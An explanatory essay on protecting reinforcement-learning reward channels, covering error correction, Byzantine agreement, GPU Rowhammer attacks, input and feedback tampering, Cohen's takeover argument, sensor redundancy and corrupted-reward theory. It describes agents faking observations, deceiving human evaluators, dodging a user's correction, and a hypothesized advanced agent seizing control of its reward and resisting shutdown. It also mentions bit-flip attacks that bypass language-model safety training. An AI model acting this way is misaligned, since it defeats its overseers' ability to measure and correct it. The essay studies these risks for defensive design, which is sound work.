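Majority voting also depends on every working computer receiving the same input. A faulty camera could send a weak signal that one computer reads as a 0 and another as a 1. The two computers would then disagree even though both work correctly.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) models a computer system with faulty units as a group of generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. Some are traitors, who may tell different things to different generals. The loyal generals must all settle on the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. With ordinary messages, tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. In a computer system, the commander is whichever unit supplies the input, and a traitor is any unit that fails, whether by accident or design.

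Three units are too few to tolerate one faulty unit. Suppose the robot's camera reports to computers A and B. A receives "dirty" from the camera, but B reports receiving "clean". A cannot tell whether B is faulty or the camera sent different reports, so A has to use "dirty" in case the camera is working. If the camera did send "clean" to B, then B has to use "clean" for the same reason. A faulty camera can therefore make two working computers use different reports.

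A third computer, C, solves the problem. Each computer sends the report it got from the camera to the other two, then takes the majority of the three reports it holds. If B is faulty, A and C still have two accurate reports each and can outvote it. If the camera is faulty instead, all three computers are working, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice.

This guarantee assumes that non-faulty units follow the procedure, that their messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that a missing message can be detected. Detecting a missing message requires roughly synchronized clocks and a limit on message delays. Lamport and colleagues count a broken connection as one of the f failures.

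Signed messages make agreement easier, provided that nobody can forge a sound unit's signature or alter its message unnoticed, and that anyone can check the signature. If A and B compare reports and find the camera's signature on both "dirty" and "clean", they know that the camera is faulty and can both use an agreed default. With signatures, sound units can agree no matter how many others fail. However, if a voter then compares the computers' answers, sound computers must still outnumber faulty ones, so tolerating f faulty computers takes 2f + 1 computers in total.

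These protections don't ensure that the input is correct. Lamport and colleagues write that if an input device is faulty, their solution can only "guarantee that all processors use the same input value". They recommend redundant devices for important inputs.

### Deliberate bit flips

The calculations so far treat memory faults as chance events, but a program can also cause them on purpose. Accessing some rows of a memory chip very rapidly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write.

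Three bits in the same word rarely flip by chance, but an attacker can look for places in memory where this is possible. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites successful attacks on ordinary computer memory with error correction (DDR3 and DDR4) and on newer DDR5 chips that correct errors internally.

*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large neural networks. The attack, on an NVIDIA A6000, lowered the accuracy of machine-learning models. It produced only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte, and error correction was enough to stop it. Error correction used 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%, and it was off by default. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud companies were renting out GPUs with that default unchanged.

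Lin and colleagues then showed that turning on error correction was not enough for some GPU models. With error correction off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of NVIDIA workstation GPU. These included 387 pairs and two triples that each fell within one protected block. With error correction on, an A6000 had 94 errors that it could detect but not repair, about one an hour. It also logged one triple flip as a successful repair when it had flipped a fourth bit, as in the robot example.

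The team used such errors to take control of the GPU's host computer. Even a detected error could help them, because the damaged data remained available briefly before the GPU shut down. NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence.

The attack needs a program running on the target GPU, and preparing it took days. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GPUs they tried or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the kind in the processors used to train Llama 3, but they do not claim that these GPUs are immune. People designed all of these attacks, but an AI agent allowed to run its own GPU programs has the kind of access the attacks require.

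A few bit flips can badly damage a neural network because of how computers store its parameters. A common 16-bit format uses some bits for a number's digits and others for its scale. If a parameter is 0.5, flipping the least significant digit bit changes it to about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Flipping the most significant scale bit changes it to 32,768, which can overwhelm everything else the network computes. A random flip will usually hit a less sensitive bit, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip. *PrisonBreak* (2025), one of the attacks that Lin and colleagues cite, bypasses language models' safety training with at most 25 targeted flips.

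Suggested defences include stronger codes, which use more memory and slow the system further, and chips that count how often a program accesses each row. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the GPUs' counters become unreliable after a few thousand.

### Valid check bits on a false score

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is a four-bit score, and the floor is so dirty that the score is 0. The memory stores the score and its four check bits as eight 0s. If one bit flips, the controller repairs it. But an agent that can already write to the reward's location in memory can change the score without using Rowhammer to flip bits.

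If the robot instead uses a normal write to store 15 in the same place, the controller computes new check bits for 1111 and stores eight 1s. Every bit has changed, twice as many as in the worst row of the table, yet the syndrome is 0 and the total is even. Error correction detects stored bits that no longer match their check bits. A normal write replaces both together, so the controller finds no error, whether the write came from the reward program or the agent.

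Redundant computers have a similar limitation. If the robot tapes a picture of a clean floor over its lens, three working computers will all score the picture at 0.97, and the voter will accept their unanimous result. Adding a fourth computer and the Byzantine procedure would only ensure that they all used the same false picture. An intruder who installs a doctored classifier through the normal update system would also change all three copies at once.

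Redundancy can still help against a tamperer who reaches only one copy. If the agent can write to computer A but not to B or C, then B and C will outvote A. This requires *privilege separation*, which means that control of one computer does not give control of the others. Designers must provide it separately, because redundant computers can still share an administrator account, an update key or a disk that the agent controls.

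### What a secret key adds

The check bits in a Hamming code follow a public rule, so anyone can compute them for any value. Cryptographic authentication uses a rule that also depends on a secret key. The reward program computes a short *tag* from the reward and the key. The learning program has the same key and recomputes the tag before accepting the reward. An agent without the key can change a 0 to a 1 but cannot produce the matching tag.

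Lamport and colleagues give a simple secret rule for signing messages that is adequate for random faults. The sender multiplies the message by a secret odd number, divides by a power of two and keeps the remainder as the signature. If the secret number is 5, the message is 3 and the divisor is 16, the signature is 15, and a random four-bit value would match it one time in 16. Designers can make an accidental match as unlikely as they want by choosing a larger divisor.

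But someone who sees the message 3 and the signature 15 can work out that the key must be 5, and can then sign anything. Lamport and colleagues therefore treat "malicious intelligence" as a separate case that requires proper cryptography. With a modern 128-bit tag, an attacker who has seen many valid examples still has no practical way to find the key, and a guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of succeeding.

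A tag can show that a reward has changed, but it can't restore the original, so designers use it alongside error correction. An old tag also stays valid, so the robot could save a tagged reward of 1 and reuse it after a day of doing nothing. If designers number the messages and include the number in the tag, the learning program can reject repeats.

Hardware can apply the same idea to memory. Lin and colleagues list memory integrity protection among the measures that can detect Rowhammer damage. Flipped bits would fail such a check, but any value written by a program with permission would receive a valid tag.

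Authentication also fails if the agent controls the process that holds the key, because it can then tag any reward it chooses and the learning program can't distinguish that reward from a real one. The guarantees of Lamport and colleagues have the same limit, since they cover the signatures of sound units and assume nothing about those of traitors. Moving the key to a separate chip prevents the agent from copying it, but if the chip tags every number it receives, the agent can still send it a 1 and get a valid tag.

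In a safer design, which works like the secure enclave, the chip runs the classifier itself and tags only its own result, so the agent cannot ask for a tag on a reward of its choice. A camera with its own key can also sign each photograph, which stops anyone from swapping the image file on its way to the chip. However, the signature is still valid if someone tapes a printed picture over the lens.

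## What can an agent still do through the inputs?

Even if the cleaning robot's dirt classifier sits on a read-only chip, error correction repairs every flipped bit, and only rewards from the genuine classifier reach the learning program, the robot can still raise its reward without access to the chip or the memory. If the classifier finds no dirt in a black photograph, the robot can cover the camera. It can also hold a picture of a clean floor in front of the lens. If a person labels the photographs, the robot can persuade that person to call a dirty floor clean.

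### Why a locked function accepts a false photograph

Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering with two formulas:

O = O(S; Θᴼ)

R = R(O; Θᴿ)

S now stands for the true state of the room and O for the photograph. Θᴿ stands for the reward function's parameters, previously written as Θ. Θᴼ describes how the camera photographs the room, including where it points and whether anything blocks its view.

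Locking Θᴿ fixes the reward for every possible photograph, but doesn't limit which photograph arrives. If a picture placed over the lens produces the same image as a clean floor, any reward function that reads only that image must give both the same reward, however well the classifier is trained.

Some changes to Θᴼ are normal, since the view changes whenever the robot turns. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended. They also define Θᴼ by the features that matter for the task, such as dirt. A camera with a picture in front of it would pass a self-test, because it still records whatever is in front of it, even though its photographs no longer depend on the dirt.

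Θᴼ is also harder to test than Θᴿ. Engineers can run the classifier on a million stored photographs overnight, but to test how rooms become photographs, they have to arrange real rooms. Θᴼ is a fact about the surroundings, so there is no file to lock or sign.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. It sees four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, which stays there wherever the agent moves. The agent earns the most by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and visiting the goal. Stepping on the special square changes Θᴼ, which changes O and therefore the reward, while Θᴿ stays the same.

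### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what would happen if an agent had complete control over its inputs. They imagined a device called the *delusion box*, which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the environment with a program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first, the box passes every observation on unchanged.

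They considered four idealized agents that no real computer could run. Each agent weighs every environment that a program could simulate and that fits its experience so far, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. In this part of the paper, none of the agents can change its own code, so their standards of judgement are fixed.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability p, and that honest work earns an average of r̄ when it does. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Working honestly is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if honest work would earn a perfect reward in a world without the box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when:

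p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent has to be 67% sure that the box exists. If it earns 0.8, the threshold is 83%.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its utility function gives it 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and that value halves with every step it takes. If it can fake the right observations in three steps but honest work takes ten, faking is better as soon as p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or one in 128. Removing the reward signal doesn't help here, because the utility function also depends on observations.

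The prediction-seeking agent gains utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and it learns nothing about the world from observations that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that a version that already knows its true environment will not consistently use the box, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. But this agent would be little use as a cleaner, because its utility doesn't depend on whether the floor is clean.

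The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify its reward without changing the rest of what it observes, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Once the box guarantees full reward, the reinforcement-learning agent can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, it then does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

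These arguments are about ideal agents, which can use the box without effort or risk. A real robot has to find a way to falsify its inputs, and may damage itself or get caught.

### When the input is a person

For many tasks, a person looks at the work and scores it, so what that person sees is the input to the reward function. A robot that pushes dirt behind the sofa before its owner inspects the room is tampering with that input, just as if it had covered a camera lens.

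People also supply the labels that train a classifier. Everitt and colleagues call interference with this process *feedback tampering* and class it as function tampering, because the labels eventually change Θᴿ. But the robot uses the same method as before, giving a false impression to someone who then changes the classifier with full permission. A lock on the classifier stops the robot from editing it but doesn't alert the designers when they have been misled.

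An agent can also influence feedback by avoiding it. In another grid example from Everitt and colleagues, the reward function mistakenly gives more reward for rocks than for diamonds until the agent meets its user, who corrects the mistake. The agent can earn more reward by walking around the user, which prevents the correction without lying to the user or altering a label.

Everitt and colleagues mention that some people have hypothesized that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If so, and if the intended task is to show people useful content, these algorithms are already tampering with their reward process. The paper offers no evidence for this hypothesis.

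### Two explanations for the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to tamper with its inputs even if its designers knew exactly what they wanted. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

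He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is. This removes the problem of measuring the right thing. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect that reward.

Two hypotheses explain everything the agent has experienced. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera records. They have always made the same predictions because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

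The agent can separate them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The cleaning robot could run the same test with a printed picture:

| Floor | What the camera sees | Reward if it tracks the floor | Reward if it tracks the camera | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The clean floor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty | The dirty floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty | A picture of a clean floor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
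| Clean | A picture of a dirty floor | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Normal operation covers only the first two rows. In the other two, the distal hypothesis makes the wrong prediction. The agent then has a reason to control what the camera sees and no longer has a reason to clean the floor.

Cohen and his co-authors expect this to be disastrous if the agent is capable enough and plans far ahead. People would remove the paper once they noticed it, so the agent would do better to first make sure they couldn't. It would also never finish protecting the camera. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors write that more energy could always reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, such as an asteroid or a meddling human. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

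### Which assumptions are in dispute?

The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen discusses how each might fail, both in the interview and in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | A case where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It never considers where its reward comes from |
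| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers make it unusually cautious or train it to imitate people |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal hypothesis | It knows only a narrow world, such as chess |
| 4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It values only its next few rewards |
| 5. With enough possible actions, it can probably take control of its reward, unless a theoretical argument rules this out | Its designers physically contain it |
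| 6. It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | It is not advanced enough |

He estimates a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously advanced agent built by people who aren't trying to avoid the problem. This is a personal judgement, and he made it deliberately optimistic.

Critics mainly dispute the first assumption. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a trained agent generally does not pursue reward. Training uses rewards to adjust the agent's behaviour, but the agent need not care about them or even represent them. The podcast's host compares this to breeding the best-performing dog from each litter. The dogs get better at the task without learning that someone is selecting them.

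Turner later said his essay is about *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly in response to reward, without building a model of its environment. A commenter on *when is reward ever the optimization target* disputes the essay's claim even for these methods, because of *meta-learning*, in which training produces an agent that learns as it runs.

Cohen makes a similar reply. He imagines an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do well, it has to use the score to work out what counts as success in each game. He argues that an agent that earns high rewards across many new tasks must be deliberately pursuing reward. He accepts that a chess program might pursue winning instead, because "I win at chess" is a much simpler explanation of its rewards than one involving a computer on planet Earth.

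The video-game example is good evidence that some agents have to treat a score as information about their goal, but not that they will treat a fake score as success. Suppose the robot covers its lens with the picture and receives a reward of 1. If it is trying to maximize the number it receives, it has learned how to do that. If it treats the number as fallible evidence about the floor, it has learned only that the camera is easy to fool. Much of the disagreement is about which of these agents training would produce.

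Designers could try to teach the agent the difference by deliberately covering the camera and pressing a button to mark the resulting rewards as false. But Cohen points out that the data would still fit another proximal hypothesis, that the reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He thinks enough complications like this might make the proximal hypothesis so elaborate that the agent would ignore it, but he leaves the question open.

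### Would a tamper-proof channel block the argument?

The podcast's host asks whether tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals) would help. Cohen answers that his argument already assumes interference is very hard, since the agent would have to take over the world to keep control of its reward.

The answer also depends on where the protection starts, because each barrier moves the robot's point of intervention further from the computer. Sealing everything from the image sensor to the reward's place in memory prevents tampering along that stretch, but the test with the paper still works because it happens in front of the lens. If the designers put the lens out of reach, the robot can still alter the scene or deceive the people who maintain the camera.

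The conclusion would not follow if the whole channel, from the floor to the reward, were tamper-proof. No action could then make the reward differ from the state of the floor, so both hypotheses would lead to the same plans, and a robot following either would clean. Cohen's fifth assumption amounts to doubting that designers will usually achieve this.

Cohen offers one exception, a design called Boxed Myopic AI. The agent and a human operator stay in a sealed room for an entire training episode. Tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal, and the agent values only the rewards it receives before the episode ends. He thinks people could probably build this, but doubts that many developers would make the effort unless regulations required it.

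A less complete barrier could still be useful against a weaker agent. Cohen thinks that an agent that plans ahead but can't take over would gain little by tampering, because people would notice and shut it down. This wouldn't deter an agent that learns by trial and error without anticipating a shutdown. If such a robot happened to block its lens and received a high reward, training would strengthen the habit. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. (They prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper.)

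### What does a signed photograph prove?

A chip in the camera can sign each photograph with a private key, and the reward program can check the signature. The program can also send the chip a new random number each time and require the signature to cover that number, so an old photograph fails the check.

If nobody has stolen the key, a valid signature proves that this particular chip signed this exact image, and the random number proves that it did so recently. It doesn't prove that the image shows the robot's floor:

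| Source of the false photograph | Does it pass the check? |
|---|---|
| A program edits the photograph after the chip signs it | No |
| A program resends yesterday's photograph | No |
| Someone connects another image source to the signing chip | Yes |
| Someone moves the camera to a cleaner room | Yes |
| The robot holds a picture in front of the lens | Yes |

Designers can deal with the third case by sealing the image sensor and the signing chip in one housing that erases the key if anyone opens it. But the camera can't record the floor without letting in light from the room, so it can still be fooled by changes to that light.

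Other sensors have the same limitation. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its satellite navigation receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving. Signatures on the satellites' messages would not fix that bug. They would not fully protect a receiver without the bug either, because it calculates its position from each signal's arrival time. Delaying a genuine signal can make the position wrong without altering the message or its signature.

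Designers can make it harder for an agent to pass off a picture as the real scene by changing the scene unpredictably. For example, the reward program could switch a lamp on and off at random and check that the photographs brighten and darken to match. A printed picture taped tightly over the lens would fail this test, but a screen that copied the lamp's timing might pass.

### Guarding the camera and the room

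The designers could also fix the camera to the ceiling, where the robot can't reach the lens to cover it, but using a separate camera for the reward has a drawback. If the robot navigates by the same camera that determines its reward, covering the lens also blinds it. Everitt and colleagues note that this gives an agent some reason to keep its observations accurate, and that the reason disappears when the reward function has a separate source of observations. The robot could then falsify the ceiling camera's view and still see where it was going, so designers should protect a separate camera better than they would a shared one.

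Protecting the reward channel also requires guarding the scene. A robot that can't touch the ceiling camera can still slide a rug over the dirt or park in front of a stain. A human guard would catch many such tricks, especially if they walked around and lifted the rug. The guard then becomes part of the trusted base, and the robot may gain from misleading them.

Some proposals have a person approve every action before the agent takes it. Cohen expects this to add almost no safety against an agent capable of taking over the world, because any plan to do so would already have to consist of actions that looked harmless. A cleaning robot is much less capable, and a person would probably reject "cover the camera". They might approve "move the rug", because that is also a normal part of cleaning. A second camera at floor level could show whether the dirt was still under the rug, as long as the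 robot couldn't fool both cameras in the same way.

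## When does agreement between several signals show that a reward is real?

The designers could add sensors that work differently from the camera, since a trick that fools one camera might also fool a second. Suppose they fit the cleaning robot with a dust sensor, which counts the particles entering its intake, and a scale under its bin. After a good clean, the photograph should show a clean floor, the dust count should be low and the bin should be heavier. The reward program turns each reading into a score from 0 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.9. It also needs a rule for when the scores disagree.

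### Acceptance rules and their costs

Under a *unanimity* rule, the robot earns its reward only if all three signals pass, while a *majority* rule requires only two. For a graded reward, the designers can use the *median*, which is the middle score, or the *minimum*, which is the lowest. With a pass mark of 0.9, the median passes only when at least two scores do, as under the majority rule, and the minimum passes only when all three do, as under unanimity.

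Suppose the floor is filthy and the camera, dust sensor and scale correctly score it 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40. The robot then tapes a picture over its lens, which raises the camera's score to 0.97. The average of the three scores jumps from 0.30 to 0.52, but the median rises only to 0.40 and the minimum stays at 0.20. With one false score, the median still can't fall outside the range of the two genuine ones. To get a high reward, the robot must falsify two signals if the reward is the median, and all three if it is the minimum.

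The stricter rules reject more honest work. If each signal is wrong with probability p, on clean and dirty floors alike, and the errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, as with three computers. Unanimity wrongly accepts a dirty floor with probability p³, but wrongly rejects a clean one with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. If p is 1%, the results are:

| Rule | Dirty floors rewarded | Clean floors refused | Runs a person must inspect |
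|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 1% | None |
| Majority, or median with a pass mark | 0.03% | 0.03% | None |
| Unanimity, or minimum with a pass mark | 0.0001% | 3% | None |
| Human review of every disagreement | 0.0001%, plus the reviewer's mistakes | 0.0001%, plus the reviewer's mistakes | 3% |

Requiring every signal to agree also lets one broken sensor block every reward. A hair across the dust sensor's beam could cause this, as could someone sabotaging a sensor. If the designers use the lowest score as a graded reward, it understates good work even when every sensor functions properly. For example, when honest scores vary evenly between 0.9 and 1, the median averages 0.95 and the lowest score averages 0.925.

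Wrongly refused rewards can teach the robot bad habits if they follow a pattern. For example, if the owner has already swept, the floor is clean but the bin stays light, so the run fails the weight check. If a reward required every signal to agree, the robot would learn to avoid tidy rooms, or to game the extra check by tipping out its bin and collecting the same dirt again.

Withholding the reward until a person has looked avoids most of these mistakes, but 100,000 training runs would need about 3,000 inspections. The designers also have to decide what the learning program does with disputed runs in the meantime. If it discards them, a robot that has cleaned badly can cause a disagreement on purpose to avoid the low reward. Counting disputed runs as 0 until the inspection removes that incentive but penalizes honest work for longer.

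Engineers use similar rules elsewhere when there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs' results differed.

### Shared causes and repeated attempts

The figures in the table depend on independence. Suppose instead that a tenth of each signal's errors come from a common cause that makes all three wrong together, such as a fault in the computer that reads them. Each signal is still wrong 1% of the time, but 0.1% is now shared and 0.9% is independent. The majority's error rate becomes approximately:

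0.001 + 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

The rate of false acceptance is then 0.12%, about four times the earlier figure. If the sensors must be unanimous, the rate rises a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%. Adding more sensors with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared 0.1% remains however many there are.

An agent also gets many attempts. If each one has a probability a of a false acceptance, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one in n attempts is:

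1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

| Rule and type of error | False acceptance per attempt | At least one in 1,000 attempts | At least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, independent errors | 0.03% | 26% | 95% |
| Majority, a tenth shared | 0.12% | 71% | Over 99.9% |
| Unanimity, independent errors | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Unanimity, a tenth shared | 0.1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A false acceptance matters more if the agent can repeat it. A brief electrical fault that affects two sensors at once may never recur. But if the robot finds a corner where glare hides the dirt from the camera and a draught carries dust away from the intake, it can collect the false reward on every visit.

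An error rate of 0.03% could mean that every run carries the same risk, or that in about one place in 3,400 both sensors are wrong every time. Engineers who test the sensors in randomly chosen places would measure the same average in both cases. In the second case, an agent that searches for reward will end up spending most of its time in the places where both sensors are wrong, and its own error rate may approach 100%.

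Error rates measured in random tests are also a poor guide to errors that the robot causes deliberately. Glare and draughts may rarely coincide by chance, but a robot can cover its lens and block its intake in the same minute. A graded reward can make such tricks easier to find than a pass-or-fail reward would, because each small rise in a false score shows the robot which way to continue.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

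Designers might hope to get independent errors by asking separate teams to write the grader. In *N-version programming*, as software engineers call this method, several teams write a program from the same specification and a voter compares the programs' outputs. The method relies on different programmers making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Working separately, the students wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Before being included in the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version.

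The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

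About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, several programmers tested for an angle of zero or 180 degrees, but not both. This fault caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, always on tests that the first had also failed. The common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities, so bad habits shared by students at one university don't fully explain them.

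The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, most of them written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted two versions as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers, so some of the 1,255 cases would not have made a voter accept a wrong answer. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

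Showing that particular programs fail independently of each other is also difficult. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

Cost once limited the method, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with them again. If one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

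Three separately written dirt classifiers for the robot would probably struggle with the same photographs, such as those of dark floors in poor light. A scale avoids that problem because it doesn't use light.

### Two frozen sensors that agreed

Sensors can share a failure too. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the systems of an Airbus A320 before its return to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, published its final report as *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010).

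The aircraft had three *angle-of-attack* sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The flight computers use the sensors to prevent this.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the newly painted aircraft without protecting the sensors, contrary to the cleaning procedure. Water entered two of them and froze during the cruise. Both sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at angles normal for cruising, and the monitoring system gave no warning. Albright, who reproduces the BEA's findings in a case study, gives the angles as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

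The crew later tried to demonstrate the stall protection at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual called for about 14,000. They slowed down and waited for the protection to act, but the frozen sensors had disabled it. A stall warning then sounded and the crew lost control. David and Sartorius (2011), in *Hands across the sea*, write that the warning showed the third sensor was working at that point. One accurate sensor had not been enough to keep the protection active. The crew's improvisation and lack of training for such flights also contributed to the accident.

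Another check had detected the problem indirectly. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel used from the take-off weight. The gap between the results triggered a message for the crew to check the weight, but nobody noticed it. The fuel calculation was useful because ice in the sensors could not affect it, but the comparison could only help if somebody acted on the result.

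*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes a later incident in which two of three sensors froze and a computer discarded the third sensor's data because they differed from those of the other two. The aircraft was descending at the time, and afterwards the pilot had to keep pulling back on the stick to fly level.

The reward program could detect a stuck sensor by checking that each signal changes when it should. If the robot empties its bin and the scale still reads two kilograms, the scale is stuck, even if the dust sensor and the camera agree with it.

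### Learning from a corrupted reward

These cases show that agreement can mislead, but not how much agreement would be enough. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give a mathematical answer for a simplified world. The world consists of a finite number of *states*, or situations in which the agent can find itself. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent sees only an observed reward R̂(s):

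R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

The corruption function C describes how the channel distorts the reward in each state. In an uncorrupted state, C leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward, so C turns any true reward there into 1. The model does not distinguish between tampering, gaming and accidental faults, because all of them can make the observed reward differ from the true one.

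Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knows the truth from the start. They first prove a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If any pattern of rewards and any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. The corruption also differs between the two worlds, so that the observed rewards are identical. An agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both.

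Let M be the highest average true reward available in the first world, m the lowest, and g the average the agent gets there. Its regret per step is M − g. In the mirror world the agent gets 1 − g and the best available is 1 − m, so its regret is g − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of that. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but without further information the reward for baking a cake could equally be the false one.

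Some limit on corruption is therefore necessary. The paper assumes that some states may be known to be safe, such as a laboratory where the designers have checked everything, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. These assumptions are still not enough for ordinary reinforcement learning, even when good rewards are plentiful and the agent can move around freely. If two of 100 risky states are corrupt, the average regret per step can reach 0.99 out of 1.

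The same result applies to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. Such an agent has no incentive to seek a false reward, but it may have no way to recognize one. With just two corrupt states, the best and worst states could appear swapped without the agent being able to tell.

### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there. If the shower corrupts the reward, the robot has no other source to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the rewards of other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

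Suppose the only states are the kitchen and the shower, and at most one is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Either both observations are correct, both states are worth 0, or both are worth 1. With decoupled feedback, the robot hears in both states that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1. If either value were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so both values must be true.

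More generally, the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- It can learn about that state from a safe state.
- It can learn about that state from more than 2q different states.

Under the second condition, at most q reports are false and at least q + 1 are true, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The same arithmetic lets 2f + 1 computers tolerate f faulty ones. The errors don't have to be independent, so the vote is still right if all the corrupt states give the same false report.

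The average regret of an agent that treats rewards as evidence then falls to zero over time. The theorem shows that this is possible but does not guarantee that it is quick. On a five-by-five grid with five possible actions, the proof's upper limit on the expected learning time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The proof relies on random exploration, so an agent that explored systematically could learn far faster.

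The camera, dust sensor and scale do not satisfy the second condition on their own, because it depends on the number of states from which the agent receives information, not the number of instruments it carries. If all three fail in some place the robot reaches, their readings count as a single report about a corrupt state, made from that same state. An example of decoupled feedback would be the owner inspecting the kitchen and telling the robot the result while it is at its dock.

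Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations could meet the conditions, since an agent might receive them in a safe laboratory. Stories about human values might also work, because an agent could hear them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. Watching a person act is less reliable, because it mainly gives information about states near the current one.

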